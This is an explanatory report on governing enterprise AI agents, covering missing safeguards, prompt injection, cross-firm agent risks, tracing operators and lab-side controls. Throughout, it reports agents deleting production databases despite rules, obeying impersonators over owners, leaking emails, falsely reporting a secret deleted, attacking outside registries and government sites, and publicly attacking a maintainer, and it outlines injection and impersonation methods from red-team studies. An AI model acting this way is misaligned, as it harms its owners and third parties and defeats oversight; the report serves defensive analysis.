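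The agent's rules prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a database through a hosting company is not a git command, but the purpose of the rule clearly covered it. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy. That explanation may not describe what caused the action, but the rule didn't stop it. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

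Several controls were missing, and different companies held them.

| Missing control | Who held it |
|---|---|
| A token that worked only on test data | Railway had to offer one; PocketOS had to choose it |
| Keeping powerful tokens away from the agent | PocketOS |
| Confirmation before permanent deletion | Railway, for commands it received; Cursor, for commands the agent sent |
| A recent backup that the token could not delete | PocketOS |

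Crane blames the industry's infrastructure, and his criticism of the lack of confirmation is fair. But PocketOS could have limited the damage by keeping a separate, up-to-date backup, which it could have done without help from Railway, Cursor or Anthropic, whichever account of the token is correct. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company initially lost three months of reservations, which suggests that its surviving backup was about that old. The article also says PocketOS recovered its data two days later, but The Indian Express reports that the data was only partially restored, with significant gaps.

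In a similar case in 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nothing is supposed to change. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. Sotiropoulos and colleagues class the incident under "rogue agents", which directs attention to the model. Classing it as a failure of permissions would have pointed more directly to something the customer and Replit could fix.

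It's hard to say how common such damage is. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in a high count.

### Agents that staff start themselves

Many of these controls depend on the enterprise having set up the agent. But a developer may install a coding agent on a work laptop and run it under her own account. The registry should block unknown keys, but this agent uses the developer's valid key. It gets all of her permissions, and the logs record its actions as hers. NIST adds that running agents this way makes a central inventory harder to keep and encourages people to store credentials in local files.

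The enterprise still controls the developer's account. If she can't delete the live database from her laptop, an agent using her login can't either. The IT department can also restrict which programs run on company machines and which AI services those machines can reach. The enterprise won't find every agent this way, especially homemade ones, but these measures limit the damage an undiscovered agent could do.

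NIST expects people to keep running agents on their own machines. It recommends running these agents in a sandbox, a closed-off area where an agent can run code without touching the rest of the computer, or in a harness that the organisation has secured. These protections work only if staff use them. NIST argues that in consumer products the secure option must also be the easy one, and the same is surely true at work. If approval for an agent takes six weeks and installation takes five minutes, some employees will skip the approval. Managers can forbid this, but the IT department also has to offer an approved agent that is good enough to use.

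### Agents inside purchased software

A vendor may also add an agent to software that the enterprise already uses. Suppose the retailer's customer-records system gains an assistant that can edit records and send emails. The vendor chooses the model, writes the instructions and may change both in an update. It may also keep the only detailed logs. The retailer might have only an on/off switch for the assistant, or no switch at all.

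The agencies' advice on third-party components is the closest official guidance for this situation. The agencies recommend checking where components come from, keeping a registry of them and asking vendors for a software bill of materials, a list of what a product contains. This list helps when someone discovers a flaw in a component, but it doesn't show what the agent is permitted to do. The agencies also advise organisations to include only components whose owner fully understands them and accepts their risks. Taken literally, this would rule out most products with a built-in agent, because the customer can't inspect the model or its instructions.

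Limiting the product from outside is more achievable. The agencies describe a support system whose owner adds another company's scheduling component and gives it broad access without a proper review. An attacker takes over the component, uses old permission decisions to reach customers' accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The owner could have prevented much of this without seeing inside the component, by checking each request and keeping the billing systems separate.

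Where the records system connects to the retailer's own payment system or mailboxes, the retailer can likewise give the product a separate account with few permissions and keep its own log of what that account does. The retailer cannot install such limits inside the vendor's cloud. It can choose which data to upload and keep a copy elsewhere, but only the vendor can stop the assistant from changing the wrong record there.

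## What an enterprise loses when its agent acts on other people's systems

Suppose the retailer also runs a purchasing agent. When coffee runs low, the agent reads the stock data, searches suppliers' websites, negotiates with a supplier's agent and pays. If the delivery is late, it posts a complaint on a public review site. Only the first step stays inside the retailer's systems. In the other steps, the retailer can limit what its agent does and sends, but other people control what the agent receives and what happens afterwards.

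### One purchase, step by step

Reading the stock data carries little risk. The retailer owns the database, gives the agent a read-only credential, and logs each query. If the figures are wrong, its own staff can correct them.

When the agent searches supplier websites, the retailer can restrict it to approved sites, keep passwords away from it and record every page it opens, but the retailer doesn't control what the pages contain. A supplier can change a page after the retailer's staff have checked it, and on some sites strangers can too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government's industry department, mentions a flaw in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that let people edit any post without logging in. When the retailer approves a site, it is therefore trusting everyone who can edit that site, now or later.

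The supplier also keeps its own log of the agent's activity. If the agent overloads the supplier's server, the retailer's log records the requests the agent sent, but only the supplier's log records how they affected the server. The retailer has no right to inspect that log unless the supplier agrees or the law requires access.

The retailer can set a maximum price for the negotiation, restrict what its agent discloses and keep a copy of every message, but it can't see or change the instructions of the supplier's agent. That agent might falsely claim that another buyer has offered more. It might also find that the retailer's agent always raises its offer after a second refusal, and so refuse twice every time.

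Two honest agents can also agree to the same order but interpret it differently. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a coffee order for a quantity of 18, with delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent as 18 crates on 3 July. Both firms' logs would contain the same message, so the logs alone would not settle the dispute.

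The retailer also loses control of any information the agent reveals. The retailer can have its software replace customers' details with placeholders, so that the agent never handles the real ones. But the agent needs some real facts to negotiate, and if it explains why it must have the coffee by Friday, it reveals to the supplier that the retailer is running out. The same study warns that agents often disclose private information in this way even when instructed to withhold it.

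Negotiation between two firms' agents is still mostly in the future. Walmart already uses software from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, but people currently negotiate for the suppliers.

Until the agent makes a payment, the retailer has strong controls over it and can cap the amount, restrict the payees and require a person's approval. Once the agent has paid, the supplier may ship the goods or hire a subcontractor. To undo the deal, the retailer needs the supplier's cooperation, a dispute process or a court, all of which are slow compared with the agent.

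Even a spending cap can fail if the agent checks it at the wrong time. The Australian study describes a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through, a manager realises the limit was set too high and lowers it to $10,000 in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Staff could correct a software fault like this within the company, but because another firm is involved, the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The payment system would have blocked the deal if it had checked the limit again at the moment of purchase, as the cyber agencies recommend for permissions generally.

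The retailer can't fully undo the complaint, although it looks like the least serious step because it costs nothing. The retailer may be able to delete the post, but it can't delete the copies other people have saved or change what they now think of the supplier. The complaint may also be wrong. After the misread coffee order, the agent would accuse the supplier of missing a March delivery that the supplier had scheduled for July. The retailer controls the account the agent posts from, so it can require a clerk to approve each post.

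### Why outside text is a control problem

Through prompt injection, a supplier's web page can affect what the agent does as well as what it knows. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data because it receives both as one sequence of text. The paper calls prompt injection a structural feature of these systems, which means a software update won't simply remove it.

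Anyone who can write on a page that the retailer's agent reads may be able to use the agent's permissions. Suppose a supplier hides a line on its page asking purchasing agents to include the best rival quote in their first message. The retailer's access system would let the agent read the page and message the supplier, because it has permission to do both. The permissions still limit the damage, but the supplier now has some influence over how the agent uses them.

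An injected instruction can also move the agent to a channel that the retailer doesn't monitor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a demonstration in which security researchers at Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent create a new chat connection. The agent then accepted and answered messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram.

The same study cites Riegler and Gautam, who documented 506 injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one account holder. That figure doesn't show how many agents followed the injected instructions.

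Success rates are harder to establish. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who used prompt injection to trap agents in endless loops with a success rate above 80 percent. This result covers one kind of attack on older models, so it is weak evidence about a purchasing agent running on a current one. Shapira and colleagues tested agents running on two 2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, but they looked for examples of failure and did not measure rates.

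The examples are mixed. One researcher tried to make an agent spread malicious instructions to other agents, first in encoded text and then in a picture, and the agent refused both times. The researcher then typed fake administrator commands to get the agent to drop its safety rules, and it refused more than 14 variations.

Another researcher succeeded with a friendlier method, by persuading an agent called Ash to help write a constitution for its chat server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. On one of these, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the chat server because the document listed them as banned, and it shared the link with another agent unprompted. The retailer's list of approved websites has the same weakness,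 since a site's content can change after the agent comes to rely on it.

A low attack success rate would not make the retailer safe, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of working and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63 percent. Similarly, in the experiment, several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them found a way. A published rate can help a retailer compare models, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much an agent should be able to spend.

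The retailer can do more by separating reading from acting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a setup in which one agent reads and rewrites untrusted text but has no permission to act on it. The retailer could have such an agent search the web and fill in fixed fields for the product, price and supplier. Another agent, which never sees the web pages, would place orders with approved suppliers. A hidden instruction to send money would then reach an agent that can't send any. This setup doesn't stop a supplier from publishing a false price, because a false price still fits the price field. It also makes the ordering agent less useful, because that agent doesn't receive any information that doesn't fit a field.

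### What agents did for people who were not their owners

Suppliers' staff can also write to the purchasing agent directly, so the agent needs to distinguish a supplier's request from its owner's instruction. Shapira and colleagues tested how agents handle this in a live setting. They set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them over two weeks and try to break them.

The agents used OpenClaw, and each ran on its own virtual machine. They had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and a memory that lasted between conversations. They could run any command on their machines and edit their own instructions. Each agent had an owner who administered it. Anyone else who talked to it was a "non-owner" with no authority over it.

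The agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, unless the request looked obviously harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent called Ash to provide a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number that the team had planted in an email, but supplied the number along with bank details when the researcher asked for the emails themselves.

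A researcher who was not Ash's owner changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. Ash detected the different user ID in the original channel and refused to cooperate, but in a new private channel it accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and the researcher was able to reassign administrative access.

After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to produce a result similar to the purchasing agent's mistaken complaint. Posing as the owner, the researcher gave Ash a fabricated accusation against a named person and told it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its full contact list, and within minutes recipients were asking about the message. The owner could send a correction but could not delete the accusation from other people's inboxes.

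The reverse happened when a non-owner asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its own email program, which cut off its access to email, and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

It is debatable how much of this applies to a firm. The agents had far more access than the cyber agencies advise, and ordinary limits would have prevented some of the worst results. The software was also an early version with frequent faults, and the team did not document every failed attack. Agents running on different models had different owners and faced different attacks, so the cases can't show which model is safer. But the problem of authority would remain even in a well-run firm, because a purchasing agent can't negotiate if it ignores everyone except its owner.

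Shapira and colleagues list five parties who could be responsible for the email reset: the non-owner who asked for it, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, OpenClaw's developers and the company that trained the model. They conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". At minimum, they want builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists, what it can plausibly achieve and which failures remain.

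That conclusion seems too pessimistic for the retailer's case. The retailer knows that strangers will write to its purchasing agent and can restrict what their messages may trigger, so it should answer for those restrictions. It is less clear how responsible the lab is for a model that can mistake a stranger for the owner, since nobody has yet shown how to remove that weakness through training.

### When two organisations' agents meet

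The retailer can set its own restrictions, but some failures arise when two firms' agents interact, and neither firm can prevent these alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* groups these interactions by the rules the agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation runs all the agents and sets all the rules. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept common terms, such as those of an online marketplace. In "open environments", the agents share no terms, and the paper advises treating every other agent as potentially hostile.

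According to the study, an organisation moves from one group to another by deciding where to use agents. But it warns that a system built for human customers or suppliers may be in the wrong group. If the retailer opens a chat service for suppliers' staff and a supplier connects an agent to it, the retailer is dealing with an outside agent without having decided to. The retailer may not know this, because the supplier doesn't have to disclose the change.

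The table gives examples of failures the study describes under federated governance, with controls that depend on the other firm or on a shared platform.

| Failure | Example | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Miscommunication | Two agents interpret "18" as bags and as crates | Agreed meanings for order terms; joint tests |
| Spreading infection | Injected text passes from the supplier's agent to the retailer's | Labels that record where each piece of text came from |
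| Deceptive bargaining | An agent claims to have finished a job that it has not finished | Standards of conduct; cancellation periods |
| Overuse of a shared resource | Agents exhaust a service that all of them need | Quotas or charges that the platform enforces |
| Price collusion | Sellers' agents learn to follow one another's price rises | Monitoring of prices across all sellers |
| Destabilising reactions | Many buyers' agents switch supplier at once | Delays before purchases; automatic pauses |
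| Unsanctioned purchase | An agent agrees to a deal that its owner did not authorise | Confirmation of terms by both agents; a cooling-off period |
| Broken attribution | Each firm's records stop at its own boundary | Shared identities and a log that reveals tampering |

Some of these controls take little effort. The retailer and a regular supplier could agree in a single email whether quantities mean bags or crates and how to write dates. A cooling-off period is more valuable because it restores some of the retailer's ability to reverse a purchase, but the supplier has to wait before it can treat the sale as final.

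Price collusion is different because the firm that runs the agent usually profits from it. Sellers' agents can learn that competitors follow when they cut prices, and settle on higher prices without communicating. The study cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing software. That software did not use language models, but agents that use them have colluded in simulations. Customers pay more, and a retailer has little incentive to investigate an agent that is raising its margins. The marketplace can detect the pattern more easily because it can see every seller's prices.

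Whether marketplaces provide such controls may depend on who is liable when something goes wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a closed workshop of legal experts, technologists, researchers and former officials. Participants expected liable platforms to restrict agents' capabilities and require strict identification, and liable customers to adopt agents cautiously. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of an invited group and not a finding about how platforms behave.

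The evidence behind the table is also uneven. Much of it comes from simulations, demonstrations and older automated trading. Few of the companies the Gradient Institute consulted had agents designed to coordinate with one another, and those that used agents with outsiders mostly gave them narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents. Companies also have reputational reasons to keep quiet about failures they discover internally. The study is therefore more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

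The study lists testing among the open problems. Two agents can each pass their own firm's tests and still fail when they interact, and the retailer can't copy the supplier's agent into its test environment. It could build a stand-in, but it would have to guess how the real agent works. A shared test environment would be better, though somebody would have to run it and persuade competing firms to enter their agents. Incompatible software is another obstacle, because the two firms may not be able to use the same identity system if their vendors use different standards.

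In open environments, the retailer can't rely on a supplier's reputation score, because one operator can register many agents that give one another high ratings. Preventing this requires identities that can be traced to a real person or organisation, but no widely trusted body issues them for agents.

There is also no established way to stop a failure that has spread across several platforms. Suppose an attacker alters a popular price-comparison tool so that its results contain malicious instructions. The retailer can stop its own agent and block the tool, but agents at dozens of other firms may still be using it. Stock exchanges can pause trading on their own markets when prices move too fast. An equivalent pause for agents would require the operators of several tool directories, marketplaces and identity services to act together. The study found that no standards body has brought these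 operators together, and that it is unclear whether an operator that ordered a pause would have legal protection for the interruption it caused.

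## How the affected party can identify an agent and trace its operator

Suppose thousands of automated requests overload a small website's server. The site's owner wants to know whether an AI agent sent them, who operates it and how to reach that operator. Her server's log records the time of each request, the page requested, the network address it came from and the name the visiting program sent, but none of these necessarily leads to the operator.

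Participants at the Institute for Security and Technology workshop warned of a growing "traceability crisis", because most login and logging systems are designed for actions that have an identifiable person behind them. They expected investigators to rely increasingly on probabilistic attribution, which means judging how likely a particular operator is to have been responsible.

### How a site can recognise an agent

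The oldest way to identify an agent is by the name it declares. A web request can include the name of the program sending it, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training-data crawler. A site's owner can list these names in a public file called robots.txt, with the pages each program should avoid. Operators choose the names themselves and no outside body issues them, so a name alone doesn't prove who sent the request. Some operators also publish their network addresses, which lets a site detect impostors using their programs' names. Published addresses don't help a site identify an agent that sends the name of an ordinary browser.

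A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that someone holding the secret key signed the request for that site. This gives the site a stable identity for the operator, which it can allow, limit or block. It doesn't prove that the operator is honest, or even a registered company, since anyone can buy a web address and publish a key there.

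The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the general signing method in 2024. In 2025 it set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to adapt the method for bots and agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests that year. But signing is voluntary, and an unsigned request might come from a person, an honest operator that hasn't adopted the method, or someone hiding their identity. A site that refused all unsigned requests would also turn away people using ordinary browsers.

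An agent identifier would link the agent to a verified operator. The issuer, perhaps a platform or an industry registry, would check the operator's identity, assign a number or certificate and record the match. The website's owner could then report the number to the issuer. The identifier is only as reliable as the issuer's checks, and it may lead to the wrong party. If a lab registered one identifier for an assistant with millions of users, that identifier would lead the owner to the lab and not to the user who gave the agent its task.

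An operator can avoid all this by not registering, and the Gradient Institute found that there is not yet a widely trusted issuer to register with. The workshop's participants judged that existing ways of tracing agents are unevenly adopted and too brittle for fast actions that are hard to reverse.

Payment mandates apply only to purchases, so the owner of a free website will never see one. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy. It might set limits, such as coffee for less than $300, or approve an exact basket. The shop and the payment companies can check the signature, which proves that the user authorised the purchase but not that the agent behaved well on the site beforehand.

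She can still recognise some uncooperative agents by their speed or unusual patterns of requests. That may be enough to block them, but not to identify who runs them. The network address may lead to a hosting company, which knows its customer but will rarely name them without a legal order. If the agent works through somebody else's website, the address leads to that website instead.

### When the user agrees and the site refuses

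A site may also want to refuse an agent that has its user's permission. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant didn't identify itself and looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an assistant acting for a customer has the same permission as the customer.

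In March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of password-protected Amazon accounts. The judge distinguished the customer's permission from Amazon's, a distinction that matters under the computer-access law Amazon relied on. An appeals court suspended the order later that month. As of March 2026, no final ruling had decided whether a site can refuse an agent sent by its own customer.

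The judge's distinction is persuasive, because a shop can ban a customer's friend even if the customer has given the friend her password. Perplexity also has a point, because a large shop could refuse agents to keep out assistants that compete with its own. Whoever wins, an operator that expects a refusal has a reason not to identify its agent, so signed requests would come mostly from the operators that worry sites least.

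### The attack on RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share packages of code written in the Ruby language. On 11 May 2026, agents began uploading hundreds of malicious packages to it. Publishing requires an account, but the accounts did not help identify the operator. According to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, the agents opened a new account every two to three minutes. RubyGems had to close registration for four days, which also kept out legitimate new users.

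Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to agents OpenAI was running internally. They used the public packages and had no access to the agents' reasoning records.

Part of their evidence was the label "oai", which appeared in the name or author field of hundreds of packages. The label is weak evidence on its own because anyone could have added it. The code also looked AI-written, but that doesn't link it to a particular company.

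The best evidence came from the earlier discovery of a group of agents that had taken over a little-used German-language wiki and turned it into a message board. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the RubyGems agents accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents and retrieved information in the same ways. In addition, 1,397 packages mentioned a web service that the wiki agents had used heavily.

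In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post named after the report, the programmer Willison (2026) finds this similarity the most convincing part of the report. He seems right, because an impostor could hardly have copied habits that researchers described only in September. But the similarity pointed to OpenAI only because OpenAI had already admitted to running the wiki agents. Without that admission, it would have suggested a common source without identifying it.

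OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. In its statement, which Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey quote in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, the company described the agents' tasks as benign and the information they retrieved as public. It didn't mention the agents' attempt to steal users' credentials, and the researchers don't know whether that attempt succeeded. If RubyGems had known in May who operated the agents, it could have asked OpenAI for their records and warned any affected users straight away.

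The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the registry about the attack. Willison sees two explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own logs, or it found the attack and didn't report it. If the first is correct, even a perfect identifier would have led RubyGems to an operator that didn't know what its agents had done.

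### The attempts on Library and Archives Canada

Library and Archives Canada still doesn't know whose agents tried to break into its website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes 899 requests for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, sent to the agency's search service on 28 May and 9 June. Thirteen contained simple hacking attempts, which apparently failed.

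The researchers found the requests in the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch and save a page on demand, so the Canadian agency's own log would presumably lead to the archive. Signed requests would not have helped, because any signature that reached the agency would have been the archive's.

Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but they note that the requests resemble activity from about the same time that they have attributed to OpenAI. The similarities include the use of the same archive, the aggressive search for obscure facts and the probing for weaknesses. Cable and colleagues are right to be cautious, because another lab's agent with a similar task and restrictions might well discover the same archive and try the same things.

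They had more evidence in the case of the US Department of Education, whose website received more than 200,000 requests through the archive on 17 June. More than 10,000 of these carried a tag beginning with "oai". Almost all the tagged requests used combinations of search values that matched one question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research made by Google. The match is good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but any lab can use a public test, so identifying who ran them depends much more on the tag and on the resemblance to earlier activity.

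Timing can strengthen the evidence from such a resemblance. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, an earlier Transluce report by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), examines thousands of requests that agents sent through a website-scanning service. These requests fell sharply on the same day as the activity on the German wiki. The report directly links the wiki agents to two hacking attempts, on the data provider Data USA and an Australian health agency, but doesn't directly link them to a third, on a university library in New Mexico. The researchers warn that the public records are incomplete, so they can't rule out successful attacks that left no public trace.

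Transluce told the Canadian government about the attempts on 28 September, four months after the first one. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports that Canada's cyber security centre had no indication of a breach. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and in contact with Canadian officials, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

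Canada thus depends on OpenAI, which may have had nothing to do with the attempts to search Canada's records. If OpenAI finds nothing, Canadian officials will have trouble checking that answer, and no other lab has a particular reason to look.

Other cases have even fewer leads. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists three October 2026 posts by volunteers, two of which are marked "Model and operator unknown". The third names models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok. Knowing the model helps, but the name of an open-weight model may not lead to its operator.

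### An agent with no evident human behind it

In February 2026 an agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw and used the account name crabby-rathbun. The project prohibits contributions from agents acting alone, so maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal two days later. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name, accused him of insecurity and claimed he was protecting his own little domain.

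Shambaugh could see the agent's account, but an account name doesn't identify who set up an agent. Matplotlib could reject the code and ban the account, but neither would remove a post from the agent's own website. The agent also submitted a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, where contributors recognised it because it had kept the same name, and warned the project.

SymPy had adopted an AI policy only weeks before. In *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, Manita and Amari (2026) quote someone on its mailing list who pointed out that the policy assumes a human is operating the tool and is responsible for the result. They compare the policy with those of five other open-source organisations and find that only LLVM, which makes tools for building software, and matplotlib provide for an agent with no human behind it.

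| Organisation | Main demand on contributors who use AI | Rule for an agent acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Review and label AI output; answer questions about it without the AI's help | Prohibited |
| matplotlib | Understand the change and explain why it is correct | Prohibited; the project may ban the account or report it to GitHub |
| SymPy | Disclose AI use; understand and defend the change | None |
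| OpenInfra | Label AI output; understand it | None |
| Apache | Check licences; labelling recommended | None |
| Linux Foundation | Check licences and the AI tool's terms of use | None |

The comparison covers public records up to 7 May 2026. Manita has a stake in the argument because he proposed an amendment to close the gap in SymPy's policy and the project did not adopt it. However, the policy's wording supports him. Manita and Amari score each policy out of 30, but the totals are a poor guide to this gap. OpenInfra and matplotlib both score 18, although only matplotlib bans autonomous agents.

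A ban helps the outsider because a maintainer can reject the contribution without finding out who runs the agent. It is harder to enforce against an agent that pretends to be a person. LLVM's requirement that contributors answer questions without the AI's help is a partial test, but a maintainer has to spend time asking them and judging the answers.

That time is scarce. The software project curl ended its reward scheme for security reports on the platform HackerOne after AI-generated submissions raised the volume to roughly eight times the normal rate. Its maintainers confirmed none of these reports as genuine, compared with more than 15 percent of reports in the past. None of the six policies limits how many contributions an account can submit or covers what an agent does to a maintainer who rejects its contribution.

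A single project cannot implement every remedy itself. Manita and Amari suggest that hosting platforms flag bot accounts, verify signed contributions and let people report an account as an autonomous agent. GitHub could do this for every project it hosts, but an agent's operator could still publish an attack on a maintainer elsewhere.

### The responsibility tensor

Even when an outsider finds the operator, several companies may have contributed to the harm. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose calculating each company's share of the responsibility with a "responsibility tensor", a three-dimensional grid of numbers. Its dimensions are the party, the harm and the kind of responsibility, such as regulation or professional practice.

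The calculation starts with a map that assigns each component of the agent to the party that built, deployed or maintains it. It then needs each party's causal contribution, which the paper defines as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, if the party's relevant decisions were removed)

Suppose the retailer's agent had a 90 percent chance of overloading the small website, but would have had a 20 percent chance if the retailer had not removed a speed limit. The retailer's contribution is the difference, 0.7.

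The next input is foreseeability. A party receives a share of responsibility only if a reasonably informed actor in its position should have anticipated the harm, so a company can't avoid responsibility by failing to keep records. Any responsibility left unassigned goes to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

Finally, somebody must choose a weight for each kind of responsibility. A party's overall share is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the relevant weight. These invented scores for the overloaded website show how much depends on the choice:

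| | Professional practice | Regulation | Share if practice has weight 0.8 | Share if regulation has weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Platform vendor | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The choice of weights determines whether the vendor or the retailer bears most of the responsibility, even though the events and scores stay the same. The institutions' share is 0.20 under both sets of weights.

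Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes causal contribution directly, so they propose estimating it from the agent's records, its permissions and replays in which one element changes. Their experiments show that software can predict from the early steps of a test run whether the agent is likely to fail. In a web-browsing test, for example, the software gave one kind of misdirected search a failure risk of 0.51. This score came from data, but the researchers relied on their own interpretation when they traced the misdirected search to a tool developer who hadn't set search limits.

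The definition also has trouble with harms that have more than one sufficient cause. If two firms' agents hit the website at the same time and either would have crashed it alone, removing one agent would not have prevented the crash. The definition therefore sets each firm's contribution at zero and assigns all the responsibility to institutions. Porter and colleagues' test would count both firms as causes, because either agent was enough on its own.

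According to Hu and colleagues, the tensor still works without full records because the map alone is enough to identify the responsible parties. That may be true for an enterprise that has listed its suppliers, but Library and Archives Canada has no such map, and a formula cannot identify an unknown operator.

They also leave open how to set the weights, and accept that this takes human judgment. They argue that writing the weights down exposes disagreements about values, so people can contest them. This is a good reason for companies to agree on weights before they deploy an agent, as the paper recommends. But the website's owner would have no say in that agreement, and the companies could choose weights that shift responsibility to whichever of them she is least likely to find.

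## What a lab can control in agents that others run

Suppose the model behind the retailer's refund agent runs on the lab's computers. At each step the retailer's software sends the lab the instructions, the customer's email and the results so far, which give the lab a lot of evidence about what the agent is doing. But the lab doesn't receive the payment system's settings, so it can't tell whether the agent's account allows refunds of $200 or $200,000.

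### Controls before release

A lab can train a model to stay within its task and to refuse some tasks, but it does so without knowing what each organisation that runs the model will authorise. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives a hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to reduce customer churn, the rate at which customers leave. The agent starts contacting the facilities team about office layouts, because customers leave more often when the sales staff who serve them sit in a noisy area. Only the company can say whether the agent has gone beyond its task, because that depends on what the company wanted, but the lab can train the model to explain itself or ask first.

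Training also doesn't help when an attack bypasses the model. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes flaws in three companies' agent software that let forged instructions reach an agent's tools. In several of the attacks, the model never ran, so neither its training nor its filters had any effect.

The next control is testing. Before release, a lab can check in simulated workplaces whether the model resists prompt injection and follows limits. The lab sees everything that happens in these tests because it built them. But it can't include the retailer's order database, or the rule that a clerk added to the agent's instructions last week. Tests have also caused harm when labs' agents broke into outside systems.

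A lab can test far more when it supplies the harness as well as the model. Elad Meged of the security firm Novee found flaws in the harnesses, not the models, of coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He tested the agents in their default configurations on the vendors' own code repositories, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). The labs had the software, settings and repositories, so they could have found these flaws without knowing anything about their customers.

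A lab can also reserve its riskiest capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, for customers it has vetted. It sees the documents an applicant submits and how the approved account behaves, but not whether staff share a login or whether a security firm has the owner's permission to test a website. Someone who stole a vetted customer's API key, a credential that lets a program use another company's service, would also get that customer's access. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions an attacker who used stolen API keys.

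### Controls while customers use the model

A lab can monitor what customers ask its model to do. Anthropic has studied agents across thousands of customers who reach its models through its public interface, analysing individual tool calls without trying to infer how each customer had built its agent. It gets a more detailed view from Claude Code, its own coding agent. In the retailer's case, a lab could notice that the refund agent had proposed 500 refunds in an hour, but it couldn't easily tell whether the cause was a fault or a product recall.

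A lab sees even less if a customer uses several labs. Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally* describes how the company sends its employees' AI requests through its own gateway, which handles about 20 million requests a month and passes them to four providers. Each provider sees only the requests it receives, so it can miss a pattern that Cloudflare can see across all of them. The gateway also lets Cloudflare control data retention, and a lab can't investigate a past request if it kept no record of it.

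If monitoring reveals misuse, the lab can suspend the account. This stops the model from proposing further actions, but it doesn't cancel the agent's credentials in the retailer's systems or recall refunds already on their way, so the retailer still needs its own way to stop the agent.

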